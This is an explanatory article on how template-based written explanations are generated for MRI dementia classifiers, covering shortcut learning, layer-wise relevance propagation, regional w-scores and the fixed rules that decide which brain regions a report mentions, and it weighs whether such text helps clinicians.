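# Written explanations of medical image classifiers: how they are made and whether they help clinicians

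## What is being explained, and to whom

A medical image classifier is a trained computer model that assigns an image to a category, such as "Alzheimer's disease" or "cognitively normal" for an MRI scan of the head. Some research groups pair such a classifier with a program that writes a few sentences explaining the output, for example that one region of the brain is smaller than expected for the patient's age. Some of these programs fill in a fixed template, and others use a language model. The readers are doctors, who must decide how much weight to give an output that is sometimes wrong.

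When MRI is used to diagnose dementia, for example, a scanner produces an image of the brain and a classifier makes a prediction from it. Other software divides the same image into named regions and computes scores for each one, usually from its size and sometimes also from a relevance map, an image showing how much each part of the scan is estimated to have contributed to the prediction. A program then turns the most unusual scores into sentences. A clinician reads the prediction and the sentences, adds what they know about the patient, and decides on a diagnosis or a further test. Errors can enter at every step, and the later steps tend to hide them because a sentence can read just as fluently when the score behind it is wrong.

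### Inside the classifier

A classifier receives an MRI scan as a three-dimensional grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one small cube of the head (a voxel). In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) cropped their scans to 160 × 240 × 256 voxels, or nearly ten million numbers per head. The classifier outputs one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the prediction. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (Singh, Brima and colleagues, 2025; "XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence) used three categories (cognitively normal, Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia) and 3,253 scans from six research cohorts. Its Alzheimer's category also included people with mild memory impairment who did not have dementia, so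 a prediction of "Alzheimer's disease" does not necessarily mean that a person has dementia.

Both groups used convolutional neural networks, which combine neighbouring voxels into small patterns and small patterns into larger ones, layer by layer. An algorithm finds these patterns during training by repeatedly comparing the network's output with the recorded diagnosis for each scan and adjusting the network's parameters to reduce the error. Even the small network that Tinauer and colleagues trained has about 300,000 parameters. Anyone with the file can print them all, but none has a label such as "hippocampus", and reading them doesn't explain why the network gave a particular result for one patient. This is why people call such models black boxes.

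A classifier can succeed without detecting disease, because training favours any pattern that separates the categories, including patterns that have nothing to do with the brain. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues. In *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia*, Bottani, Burgos and colleagues (2023) found this effect in routine scans from 39 hospitals in the Paris area. Differences in image quality and in the use of an injected contrast agent had inflated balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each category) by more than 17 percentage points. Once the researchers removed these differences, performance was very poor.

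Tinauer and colleagues found a subtler fault when they trained the same network design on eight versions of 1,980 scans. Removing the skull from the images, a common preparation step, raised accuracy from about 71% to about 82%. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 82% when they reduced the skull-stripped brains to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. They concluded from this, and from relevance maps that concentrated at the edge of the brain, that the networks relied heavily on the outline that skull-stripping creates. This fault is milder than the one in Paris, because the outline of a shrunken brain does carry information about disease, but a doctor would be wrong to assume that the classifier had used the fine texture of the tissue.

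Cues of this kind are easy to find in brain scans. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank scans to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, and a simple statistical model could still predict which of six centres had made each one. It scored 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scans came from autism research, and the result doesn't show that any particular dementia classifier uses the site signal. However, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, showed that Alzheimer's classifiers can learn shortcuts related to race and sex.

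### Explaining after the fact

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the prediction and doesn't change the classifier. The procedure may trace the prediction back through the network, or it may use only the scan. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, discuss a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It learns to produce convincing sentences, but they may not match what the model computed.

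The usual alternative to post-hoc explanation is a model that is interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. The distinction is also blurry in practice. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a study of 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays, classes its text generator as self-explaining, although the model first predicts a finding and then writes text to go with it.

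### Who reads the scan, and for what

A radiologist interprets the images. *MRI for diagnosing dementia* (Akl, Dyrba and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of work. The radiologist chooses the types of image to acquire, rules out other causes such as a tumour, a bleed or a build-up of fluid, looks for general signs such as shrinkage and damage to small vessels, and then compares the pattern with those of known diseases. A neuroradiologist who rated scans for *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* also went from the general to the specific, checking first for multiple strokes, then for differences between the two sides of the brain, then for whether the shrinkage was mainly at the front or further back, and finally grading single structures.

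Radiologists write up their findings in a free-text report. When dementia is suspected, the report is likely to mention whether and where the brain has lost volume, according to *Dementia-related volumetric assessments in neuroradiology reports*. A written explanation built from regional measurements therefore resembles these reports. The four radiologists interviewed by Singh and colleagues favoured text for this reason and found relevance maps of limited use.

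A neurologist in a memory clinic, a specialist service for people with cognitive problems, has to diagnose the patient, not just describe the scan. *Implementing Early Dementia Diagnosis in Clinical Practice* (Alzheimer's Association, 2025) divides the diagnosis into three steps: determining how impaired the person is, which abilities are affected (memory, language, vision, planning), and which disease is the likely cause. The evidence includes the patient's history, an account from someone close to them, cognitive tests, a neurological examination, laboratory tests and the MRI. A specialist may add tests of spinal fluid or a PET scan for amyloid, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease.

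*The use of neuroimaging techniques in the early and differential diagnosis of dementia* (Chouliaras and O'Brien, 2023) describes the role of MRI as corroborating a diagnosis that starts from the clinical syndrome, and *Diagnosis of Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) cautions that shrinkage alone is rarely enough. The two neurologists interviewed by Singh and colleagues asked for no more than three to five key facts and were interested in judging a patient's risk and eligibility for clinical trials. Six doctors are too few to represent two professions, but the difference between the two groups is consistent with their different jobs.

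Both kinds of doctor look for atrophy, the loss of brain tissue. Atrophy shrinks deep structures such as the hippocampus, and it both shrinks and thins the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Healthy brains also shrink with age, and Akl and colleagues give a loss of 13% for the hippocampus and 14% for the frontal lobes between the ages of 30 and 80. A raw volume therefore means little without a comparison group, so software often reports a w-score, the number of standard deviations between a measurement and the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex, head size and scanner strength.

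In typical Alzheimer's disease, loss of brain tissue starts in the entorhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe. It then reaches the neighbouring hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, and later the wider cortex, especially the parietal and temporal lobes. Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases that usually disturb behaviour or language first. It tends to shrink the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, often more on one side, and to spare the back of the brain. The loss is often heavier on the right when behaviour changes most, and at the front of the left temporal lobe when patients lose the meanings of words.

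These patterns overlap. Frontotemporal dementia can also shrink the inner temporal lobe, one atypical form of Alzheimer's disease largely spares the hippocampus, and the forms of Alzheimer's disease look more alike as they advance. A small hippocampus is therefore better evidence that something is wrong than that a particular disease is present.

Radiologists often grade the atrophy by eye. On the medial temporal lobe atrophy scale, which runs from 0 to 4, the threshold for an abnormal score is 2 before age 75 and 3 from then on. Software can measure many regions at once and pick up changes that are hard to see. But Buchert (2025) points out in *Visual rating of brain atrophy in structural MRI* that the software's results often depend on the scanner and its settings. He adds that the German dementia guideline does not recommend automated analysis unless an experienced reader also assesses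 the images.

### Four properties of an explanation

Suppose a memory clinic sends a 72-year-old woman for an MRI, and the scanner leaves a faint bright band near the edge of the image. Most of the Alzheimer's patients in the classifier's training data were scanned on a machine with the same fault, and the classifier learned to associate the band with the disease. It outputs "Alzheimer's disease". Separate software correctly measures the woman's hippocampus as small for her age, and a template produces the sentence "The hippocampus is smaller than expected, as is common in Alzheimer's disease."

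How good that explanation is depends on which of the following properties one means. The definitions of "faithful" and "plausible" follow Jacovi and Goldberg, and the other two follow Kayser and colleagues.

| Property | Meaning | What to compare the text with |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The text correctly reports what made the classifier give its output | The workings of the classifier |
| Factually correct | The statements about the patient's image are true | The image |
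| Plausible | A reader finds the text convincing | The reader's opinion |
| Useful | The text helps a reader tell a right output from a wrong one | Readers' decisions with and without the text |

The sentence about the hippocampus is true, and it is plausible because neurologists expect a small hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease. But it is not faithful, because the band produced the output and would have done so even if the hippocampus had been a normal size.

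If the woman has Alzheimer's disease, the sentence directs her neurologist to real evidence for that diagnosis, though the classifier did not use it. If she has frontotemporal dementia, the sentence is still true but supports a wrong output. In both cases, the neurologist may conclude that the classifier responds to the hippocampus and trust it with the next patient, whose scan has the band but whose brain is healthy. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can deceive users in this way, leading them to believe that a model follows a rationale when it does not.

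A faithful explanation would attribute the classifier's output to a bright band near the edge of the image. No neurologist would accept that band as a reason to diagnose dementia, which is why knowing that the classifier relies on it would be most useful.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words whenever it is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions but reveal nothing about how the classifier works. An experiment in which doctors decide better with an explanation therefore does not prove that the explanation is faithful.

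Factual correctness is also much easier to check than faithfulness. Experts can compare the text with the image, as three radiologists did for Kayser and colleagues, using a seven-point scale. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers check faithfulness with indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Asking doctors does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not directly capture the network's entire decision process.

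### Testable reasons or persuasion

The argument for written explanations is that they give clinicians reasons they can test, whereas a label alone gives them little to examine. If an explanation mentions the left hippocampus, a radiologist can inspect it on the scan, and a neurologist can compare the explanation with the patient's memory tests. If the hippocampus looks normal, or the patient struggles with words but remembers recent events well, the doctor has grounds to doubt the output. This can work even if the text is not faithful to how the classifier reached its output, provided that the text is true, specific and less supportive when the output is wrong.

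The case against written explanations is that they can persuade readers whether or not the output is right. Atrophy fits several diagnoses, and a program that searches many regions will often find something to report. Among 100 independent, normally distributed measurements from a healthy person, about two would lie more than two standard deviations below the average by chance. Stricter rules reduce the number of such findings, but a wrong output can still come with a true sentence that sounds relevant. Human-like language may add to the effect. Kayser and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely more on AI systems that use it.

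Experiments can distinguish between these two accounts. If the text gives doctors reasons they can test, doctors who read it should accept more of the classifier's right outputs and overrule more of its wrong ones, a pattern researchers call appropriate reliance. If the text merely persuades, doctors should agree more often with the classifier whether it is right or wrong.

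## Turning a scan and a relevance map into regional scores

A doctor can check a statement that a brain region has shrunk only if the measurement behind it is reliable. Singh and colleagues calculate up to three numbers for each region: relevance, volume and, for cortical regions, thickness. Only relevance depends on the classifier, because separate software calculates volume and thickness.

### Two routes from one scan

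The 3,253 scans are T1-weighted, a common type of MRI that clearly separates grey from white matter. They come from six cohorts, including the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running North American study. The cohorts included 1,695 cognitively normal people, 817 with mild cognitive impairment, 548 with Alzheimer's dementia and 193 with frontotemporal dementia. The classifier's "Alzheimer's disease" category combines mild cognitive impairment with Alzheimer's dementia, so about 60% of the people in it did not have dementia.

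The first route prepares the scan for the classifier. Software evens out the image's brightness, removes the skull, aligns the brain with a standard template, and separates grey matter, white matter and fluid. The classifier receives only the grey matter map, which carries little information about white matter damage or tiny bleeds. The doctors Singh and colleagues interviewed wanted such a system to take both into account. In the work of Tinauer and colleagues, removing the skull led the networks to rely on the brain's outline.

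The classifier is a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Singh and colleagues trained several versions on different parts of the data and kept the one that performed best.

The second route measures the brain with a program called FastSurfer, which divides the original, unaligned scan into 100 named regions (segmentation). *A computational ontology framework for the synthesis of multi-level pathology reports* (Singh, Grazia and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Three neural networks label the brain in parallel, each processing slices cut in a different direction, and FastSurfer combines their labels in under a minute. Another part of the program models the inner and outer surfaces of the cortex, and the distance between them is the cortical thickness.

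Singh and colleagues then apply the same alignment to FastSurfer's regions as they did to the scan, so that each region lies over the matching part of the relevance map. They also group the 100 regions into 24 larger units, such as lobes and hemispheres.

### From the output back to the voxels

The group makes the relevance map with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the score at one of the classifier's outputs and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every voxel of the input has a share of it.

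A network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the signals from the previous layer by a set of weights and adds up the results. Let z(j,k) be what unit j contributes to unit k in the next layer: the signal from j multiplied by the weight of the connection. In its basic form, the rule for the relevance R of unit j is:

R(j) = Σₖ [ z(j,k) / Σᵢ z(i,k) ] × R(k)

The fraction in brackets is the share of unit k's total input that came from unit j. Unit j receives that fraction of k's relevance, and the rule adds up what j receives from all the units it feeds. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the voxel values add up to the output score. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, contrast this with gradient-based methods, which measure how strongly a small change in each voxel would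 change the output. A voxel can have a large gradient without having contributed to the patient's score.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the fraction then has a denominator close to zero. The alpha-beta rule avoids this by handling the two kinds of contribution separately:

R(j) = Σₖ [ α × z⁺(j,k) / Σᵢ z⁺(i,k) − β × z⁻(j,k) / Σᵢ z⁻(i,k) ] × R(k), where α − β = 1

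Here z⁺ stands for positive contributions, which raise the activity of unit k, and z⁻ for negative ones, which lower it. Suppose unit k has a relevance of 6 and three units contribute 4, 2 and −1 to it. With α = 1 and β = 0, the three units receive relevances of 4, 2 and 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, they receive 8, 4 and −6. The relevances add up to 6 in both cases, but the two settings produce different maps of the same prediction by the same network.

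Singh and colleagues chose a composite version, which applies different rules in different layers, because it keeps relevance concentrated in specific places, while some other methods spread it widely. They do not give the values of α and β in the main text of their article. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) describe a composite rule in full in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*. At the prediction layer, they add a small constant to the denominator of the basic rule, which reduces relevance where the evidence is weak. They use the alpha-beta rule in the middle layers. In the two layers nearest the image, they divide relevance equally among the connected units, which smooths the map.

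### Why the map starts from "cognitively normal"

A classifier with three outputs can yield three relevance maps for the same scan, one for each output. Singh and colleagues trace relevance from the "cognitively normal" output, whichever category the classifier predicts, because they take it to represent deviation from the normal group. Using the same output for everyone also gives them a single scale, so they can compare a person with Alzheimer's disease and a person with frontotemporal dementia region by region.

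This choice limits what the scores can explain. If the classifier outputs "Alzheimer's disease", a high relevance score for the temporal lobe relates only to whether the person is cognitively normal. It doesn't show why the classifier output Alzheimer's disease rather than frontotemporal dementia, which is often the harder question in a memory clinic. Singh and colleagues also describe relevance as a voxel's contribution to a person being classified, or not classified, as cognitively normal, so an unusual score marks a region as important without showing which way it pushed the prediction.

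Böhle and colleagues, whose network had only two categories, instead traced relevance from the Alzheimer's output, so their maps show what counted in favour of that disease. Even healthy people had some relevance, because the network gave nearly everyone an Alzheimer's score above zero. A region's relevance value therefore means little unless it is compared with the usual values in healthy people.

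### From voxels to regions

A region's total relevance depends heavily on its size. When Böhle and colleagues added up the relevance in each region, the largest regions tended to come out on top. They therefore proposed relevance density, the measure that Singh and colleagues adopted:

relevance density = total relevance in the region / volume of the region

Density removes the advantage of large regions but may favour small ones, where a few high-relevance voxels can dominate the average. Leonardsen and colleagues, who also averaged relevance within regions, found the highest values in the nucleus accumbens and the amygdala, both small structures deep in the brain, and in the parahippocampal gyrus. The group also plotted totals and maximum values, because it is not obvious which summary of a region is most meaningful.

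Dividing by a region's volume in the patient's own scan also means that atrophy can raise the region's relevance density even when the region contributed no more to the output. Suppose a region has a total relevance of 0.50 and a volume of 10 ml, which gives a density of 0.050 per ml. If the region shrinks to 8 ml and its total relevance stays the same, the density rises to 0.0625 per ml, an increase of 25%. Böhle and colleagues avoided this by using the fixed region sizes of a standard atlas, although the atlas fits each patient's anatomy less closely.

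### Comparing the patient with healthy people

The w-score puts relevance density, volume and thickness on a common scale:

W = (observed value − expected value) / standard deviation of the residuals in controls

To find the expected value, Singh and colleagues fit a linear regression to the cognitively normal participants only:

expected value = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × sex + b₃ × head size + b₄ × field strength

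Field strength is the strength of the scanner's magnet, which is 1.5 or 3 tesla in most of these cohorts. Each measure in each region has its own set of regression coefficients. The residuals are the differences between healthy participants' actual and predicted values, so their standard deviation shows how much healthy people vary for reasons the regression doesn't include.

The following invented numbers illustrate the calculation for one patient's left middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the brain.

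| Measure | Observed | Expected | Standard deviation in controls | w-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 8.6 ml | 11.0 ml | 0.9 ml | −2.67 |
| Cortical thickness | 2.45 mm | 2.80 mm | 0.11 mm | −3.18 |
| Relevance density | | | | 3.4 |

The volume score is (8.6 − 11.0) / 0.9 = −2.67, and the thickness score is (2.45 − 2.80) / 0.11 = −3.18. Thickness has the more extreme score, even though it is only 12.5% below its expected value and volume is 22% below, because healthy people differ less in thickness. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, about 4 healthy people in 1,000 would have a volume score this low.

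A w-score of 3.4 is harder to interpret for relevance than for volume. In the network Böhle and colleagues studied, relevance density was consistently low in healthy people and varied widely among patients. When controls vary that little, a modest rise in a patient's relevance density produces a large w-score. Singh and colleagues traced relevance from a different output, so their controls may have varied more. Still, there is no reason to assume 3.4 is as exceptional for relevance as for volume.

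Whether atrophy makes a w-score negative or positive depends on what the software measures. Atrophy gives negative scores for thickness and for the volume of most regions. The ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, expand as the tissue around them disappears, so atrophy gives them positive scores. A program that combines the scores has to account for this difference. The plain average of the three scores in the table is about −0.8, which looks normal even though each score is far from normal.

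In their ontology paper, Singh and colleagues tested how much information about disease the w-scores for volume and thickness carry. Using 3,433 scans from largely the same cohorts, they compared each patient's scores with the average patterns in Alzheimer's dementia and the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method ranks a random patient with one disease above a random patient with the other; 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.60 for the hippocampus alone, 0.83 for the frontal and temporal lobes together, and 0.88 for the whole brain. The information that separates the two diseases is mostly in the pattern across regions, which a sentence about one or two regions can easily leave out. Adding thickness to volume generally raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.05, so the two measures carry overlapping but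 not identical information.

### Selecting the informative scores

Many regional scores differ little between healthy people and patients. To find those that do differ, Singh and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each w-score and the diagnosis:

I(X;Y) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x,y) × log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

In this formula, p(x,y) is the probability of finding score x together with diagnosis y, and p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the fraction is 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0. The more strongly the score and diagnosis are related, the higher the mutual information.

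The researchers kept every score with a mutual information above 0.1, a threshold they chose by rule of thumb. In a group with equal numbers of patients and healthy people, a measurement that is abnormal in half of the patients and a tenth of the healthy people has a mutual information of about 0.102, using natural logarithms. It would only just pass, and although it is useful, it would miss half of the patients if used alone.

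Of the 81 scores that passed, 46 were for volume, 19 for relevance and 16 for thickness, so most came from measurements that don't involve the classifier. Singh and colleagues highlight seven areas where every available measure passed: the left entorhinal cortex, the left inferior and superior temporal regions, the left temporal lobe as a whole, and the left hippocampus, putamen and amygdala. Most of these areas fit what neurologists know about Alzheimer's disease. All seven are on the left, perhaps partly because the frontotemporal group included people with the language forms of frontotemporal dementia, which often damage the left side more.

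The 81 scores are not independent pieces of evidence. Mutual information assesses each score separately, so a lobe and the regions inside it can all pass selection because of the same shrinkage. The relevance scores also have an advantage in this selection because they come from a network trained on the same diagnoses. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same data to select the scores and to run their later analyses, including a test of how well the scores cluster people by diagnosis.

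The selection does not seem to restrict what the written explanations can mention. The left middle temporal region is not among the seven highlighted areas, but the program listed it as abnormal in one participant's report.

### Segmentation errors

Small errors can decide whether a region counts as abnormal. The rules for generating the sentences require a deviation of more than 2, and the volume score in the example is −2.67. The score would shrink to −2.0, which would not meet this threshold, if FastSurfer wrongly assigned 0.6 ml of neighbouring tissue to the gyrus, if the expected volume were 10.4 ml instead of 11.0 ml, or if the standard deviation in controls were 1.2 ml instead of 0.9 ml.

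Segmentation is hardest to get right in patients with atrophy, whose scans matter most. Böhle and colleagues warn that the regions of a standard atlas never match an individual brain perfectly and that atrophy probably makes the match worse. FastSurfer reduces this problem by outlining each patient's own anatomy, but it can still misplace a boundary. Visual checks can catch gross errors. For *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2020), Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues used software other than FastSurfer and inspected all of their more than 2,300 scans before and after processing. A hospital that wants quick automatic reports may not have the staff to do this. In their ontology paper, Singh and colleagues expect scores for whole lobes to depend less on the choice of segmentation software than scores for small regions, which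 is a reason to report scores by lobe.

Even a perfect boundary may not capture the right relevance. Leonardsen and colleagues did not find the hippocampus among their top regions, although similar studies often do. They think the cause is more likely to be the network than the disease. The network's filters cover areas larger than the hippocampus, and it may detect atrophy from the gaps around a region rather than from the region's own tissue. Under the basic and alpha-beta rules, a voxel with a value of zero contributes nothing and so receives no relevance. If these rules apply all the way to the image, a gap in a grey matter map will never receive relevance. The relevance due to the gap will go to the surrounding tissue, which may belong to another region.

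### Who counts as normal

The accuracy of a w-score depends on the healthy group used to calculate it. In the ontology study, the controls had an average age of 70, compared with 74 for the patients with Alzheimer's dementia and 63 for those with frontotemporal dementia. The regression also assumes that brain regions change linearly with age. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the atrophy of the younger frontotemporal patients. Using a single standard deviation assumes that healthy people vary as much at 60 as at 85.

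Some people with normal cognition may also be in the early stages of disease. Of the 254 ADNI controls Dyrba and colleagues used for training, 77 had a positive PET scan for amyloid. The later study by Singh and colleagues drew on the same ADNI phases. If some of these people had early atrophy, which a positive amyloid scan does not establish, they would lower the expected volumes and widen the normal range. Both effects would bring patients' scores closer to zero and hide real shrinkage.

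Research volunteers also differ from the people who come to a memory clinic. Several of the cohorts excluded people with conditions such as depression and substance abuse from their mild-impairment groups, and the healthy participants in the ontology study averaged almost 16 years of education. It is impossible to tell from these data whether a w-score of −2.67 means the same thing for a clinic patient with several illnesses as for a volunteer.

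### Differences between scanners

The regression adjusts for field strength, but two 3-tesla scanners can still produce different images because of their manufacturer, settings or software. Rahbar showed how easily models pick up such differences, as did Bottani and colleagues. Singh and colleagues mention ComBat, a statistical method for reducing differences between sites, as a possible addition to their w-scores.

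The make-up of the sample increases the risk, because all the frontotemporal patients came from two cohorts devoted to that disease, while the Alzheimer's patients came from others. The classifier's output and the regional scores could therefore reflect differences between the cohorts' scanners rather than between the diseases. Leonardsen and colleagues matched their patients and controls by site, which removes much of this problem, but they did not test their classifier on new sites. They advise hospitals to adapt any such model to their own scanners before using it.

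### The choice of attribution method

A researcher can check a volume by outlining the region by hand, but relevance has no correct value to compare it with. Instead, researchers often check whether relevance in the hippocampus rises as the hippocampus shrinks. In correctly classified patients, Böhle and colleagues found a correlation between relevance and volume of −0.56 with β = 0 and −0.36 with β = 1, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Relevance from guided backpropagation, a gradient method applied to the same network, had no significant correlation with volume (0.10). The researchers considered their maps fairly robust to β because the maps looked alike and the ranking of regions by density was relatively stable. This is less reassuring for a written explanation about one patient, because a modest change in one score can add a region to the text or remove it.

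Dyrba and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0 in the convolutional layers and found a much stronger correlation, about −0.86. The two figures are not directly comparable, partly because Dyrba and colleagues included healthy people as well as patients, and a wider range of volumes tends to strengthen a correlation. They took their result as support for the classifier's validity. It also means relevance and volume shared about three quarters of their variation, so in that data an abnormal relevance score did little to independently confirm an abnormal volume.

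The components of the pipeline can also be replaced. *An explainable framework for convolutional neural networks detecting dementia in MRI scans* (Singh, Grazia and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an advantage, because users can swap in a better attribution method or segmentation program when one appears. But a swap can change the scores, and therefore the sentences based on them, even when the scan, classifier and prediction stay the same. If a report doesn't name the methods and settings behind its scores, the reader can't tell whether a change in the scores comes from the patient or the software.

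A relevance map also does not reliably reveal a classifier's mistakes. Leonardsen and colleagues could not distinguish the maps of patients whom their classifier had wrongly labelled healthy from those of healthy people. Böhle and colleagues found that healthy people wrongly labelled as having Alzheimer's disease had less relevance on average than real patients, but in broadly the same areas. A doctor who saw only the names of the most relevant regions would be unlikely to notice either error.

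## Writing the explanation with fixed rules

Each of the 100 brain regions and 24 larger units has at least two w-scores, so a program starts with about 250 numbers for one patient, but a doctor wants only a handful of facts. Singh and colleagues choose these facts with a fixed rule and insert them into a template, a ready-made text with blanks for details such as the region's name and scores.

### The rule

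A region enters the text only if every score it has lies more than 2 standard deviations from the value expected in a healthy person. A region of the cortex has to pass on relevance, volume and thickness. Deep structures such as the hippocampus have no cortical thickness, and neither do the ventricles, so they have to pass only on relevance and volume. When many small regions pass, the program names the larger unit that contains them. The average score then determines the word for severity. In pseudocode:

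```
for each region or larger unit:
    scores = relevance, volume and, in the cortex, thickness
    if every score is more than 2 away from 0:
        mark it as abnormal

for each abnormal larger unit with many abnormal regions inside it:
    drop those regions and keep the larger unit

for each region or unit that is left:
    size = average of the scores, ignoring minus signs
    if size is 3 or less:        word = "mild"
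    otherwise, if 4 or less:     word = "moderate"
    otherwise:                   word = "strong"
    fill in the template
```

Singh and colleagues describe the rule in prose, without defining "many" or saying how the program handles minus signs. If the program ignored the signs, it would also count an unusually large and thick gyrus as abnormal if its relevance were unusual.

Requiring agreement between the scores makes chance findings rare. In a healthy person, a normally distributed score is more than 2 standard deviations above or below the average about 4.6% of the time. If the scores were independent, two would both be this extreme in about 1 in 500 healthy regions, and three in about 1 in 10,000. Volume, thickness and relevance tend to vary together, so the true rates are higher, but the rule still produces far fewer false findings than checking each score separately. The rule is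 also stricter for the cortex than for the hippocampus.

### Grouping regions with an anatomy ontology

The program can replace small regions with a larger one because an ontology records which regions belong together. An ontology is a machine-readable description of concepts and the relations between them. Singh and colleagues built theirs in the Web Ontology Language, a standard format. FastSurfer's regions are at the bottom of the hierarchy, with larger units above them, up to the whole brain. The entry for the right hippocampus, for example, contains a definition, links to two established medical vocabularies, and the regression coefficients used to calculate its expected volume.

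Each larger unit has its own regression, so a lobe's w-score is not the average of its regions' scores. Suppose a lobe consists of five regions of equal size, each 1.5 standard deviations smaller than expected. If the regions' sizes vary independently among healthy people, random differences partly cancel out in the total, and the lobe is about 3.4 standard deviations below its expected volume. If the sizes have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 1.9. A lobe can therefore be abnormal when none of its regions is, which helps to detect mild shrinkage over a wide area. A small region can also be abnormal within a normal lobe, because its shrinkage may barely change the lobe's volume.

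### A hundredth of a millimetre

The invented patient's left middle temporal gyrus had w-scores of −2.67 for volume, −3.18 for thickness and 3.4 for relevance. All three are more than 2 away from 0, so the gyrus passes. Their average size is (2.67 + 3.18 + 3.4) / 3 = 3.08, which makes the abnormality "moderate". A template might produce "Left middle temporal gyrus: moderate abnormality (volume −2.67, thickness −3.18, relevance 3.40)."

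If the thickness score were −1.9 and nothing else changed, the text would leave out the gyrus, however high its relevance score. With a relevance score of 10, the average would be 4.86, well into the "strong" range, but the program never calculates it because the gyrus has already failed on thickness. A score of −1.9 corresponds to a cortex 2.59 mm thick, and the cut-off is 2.58 mm. The voxels in the ADNI scans that Tinauer and colleagues used were about 1 mm wide. Averaging over a whole gyrus gives a more precise thickness than one voxel could, but 0.01 mm is still a very small difference to decide whether the text mentions the gyrus.

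The word for severity mixes the state of the tissue with the behaviour of the classifier. A gyrus with scores of −2.1 for volume, −2.1 for thickness and 9 for relevance has an average absolute score of 4.4 and counts as "strong", although its tissue loss only just passes the threshold. Singh and colleagues' summary lists the separate scores, so a careful reader could notice this, but one who skipped the numbers would probably assume severe atrophy.

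The same group has also combined the scores in another way. The ontology paper presents each patient's results in a circular chart that colours regions by w-score. To combine volume and thickness in one chart, Singh and colleagues use the larger of the two deviations for each region, which they call an initial solution. With a volume score of −2.67 and a thickness score of −1.9, the gyrus would appear as abnormal in the chart but be left out of the text. The group found that the two measures carry partly different information, which favours the chart's approach, because a rule that requires both to be abnormal discards whatever only one of them can detect.

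### One participant's report

Singh and colleagues illustrate the rule with an arbitrarily selected 68-year-old woman from DELCODE, a German study of memory decline and dementia. She had mild cognitive impairment, eight years of education and a score of 24 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking.

Five entries passed the test: the left superior, middle and inferior temporal regions, the left temporal lobe as a whole, and the left inferior lateral ventricle, a fluid-filled space inside the temporal lobe. The three regions are parts of the lobe, so the program dropped them. The final summary covered only the lobe and the ventricle.

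This is short enough to read in seconds, and both findings are plausible in someone with early Alzheimer's disease. However, the grouping removed the useful detail that the three temporal regions are on the outer and lower surface of the lobe. Typical Alzheimer's disease starts on the inner side, so a neurologist who reads "left temporal lobe" may assume the inner part is affected.

The hippocampus is missing even from the longer list. Hers may have been a normal size, or it may have been small but had its relevance assigned to a neighbouring region, as may have happened in the network of Leonardsen and colleagues. If that neighbour was a normal size, the rules would omit both regions, the hippocampus for its low relevance and the neighbour for its normal volume. The text is the same in each case, so a doctor can't take a region's absence from it as evidence that the region is healthy.

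### What fixed rules guarantee

The main advantage of fixed rules is that every statement can be traced to its source. A radiologist who doubts the word "moderate" can look up the three scores behind it, then the measured and expected thickness behind the thickness score, and finally the outline of the gyrus on the scan, where any mistake in the outline would be visible. Dyrba argues in *Eine Neuronale Netze Systemarchitektur für multimodale Erklärungen*, the final report on the project behind this system, that explicit features and checkpoints let people spot errors quickly and find their source.

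The same scores also always produce the same text unless someone changes the software. A hospital can therefore test the program on thousands of past scans and know that it will treat identical scores the same way next year. Two patients' reports are comparable because "moderate" has the same definition in both.

Finally, the text can't include a made-up finding, because the program can insert only the 124 regions and units in the ontology, and only when their scores pass. A segmentation error can still make the text false by producing a false score, which the template reports in the same wording as a correct one. But any false statement about a region comes from a measurement, a comparison group or a programming error, all of which people can examine.

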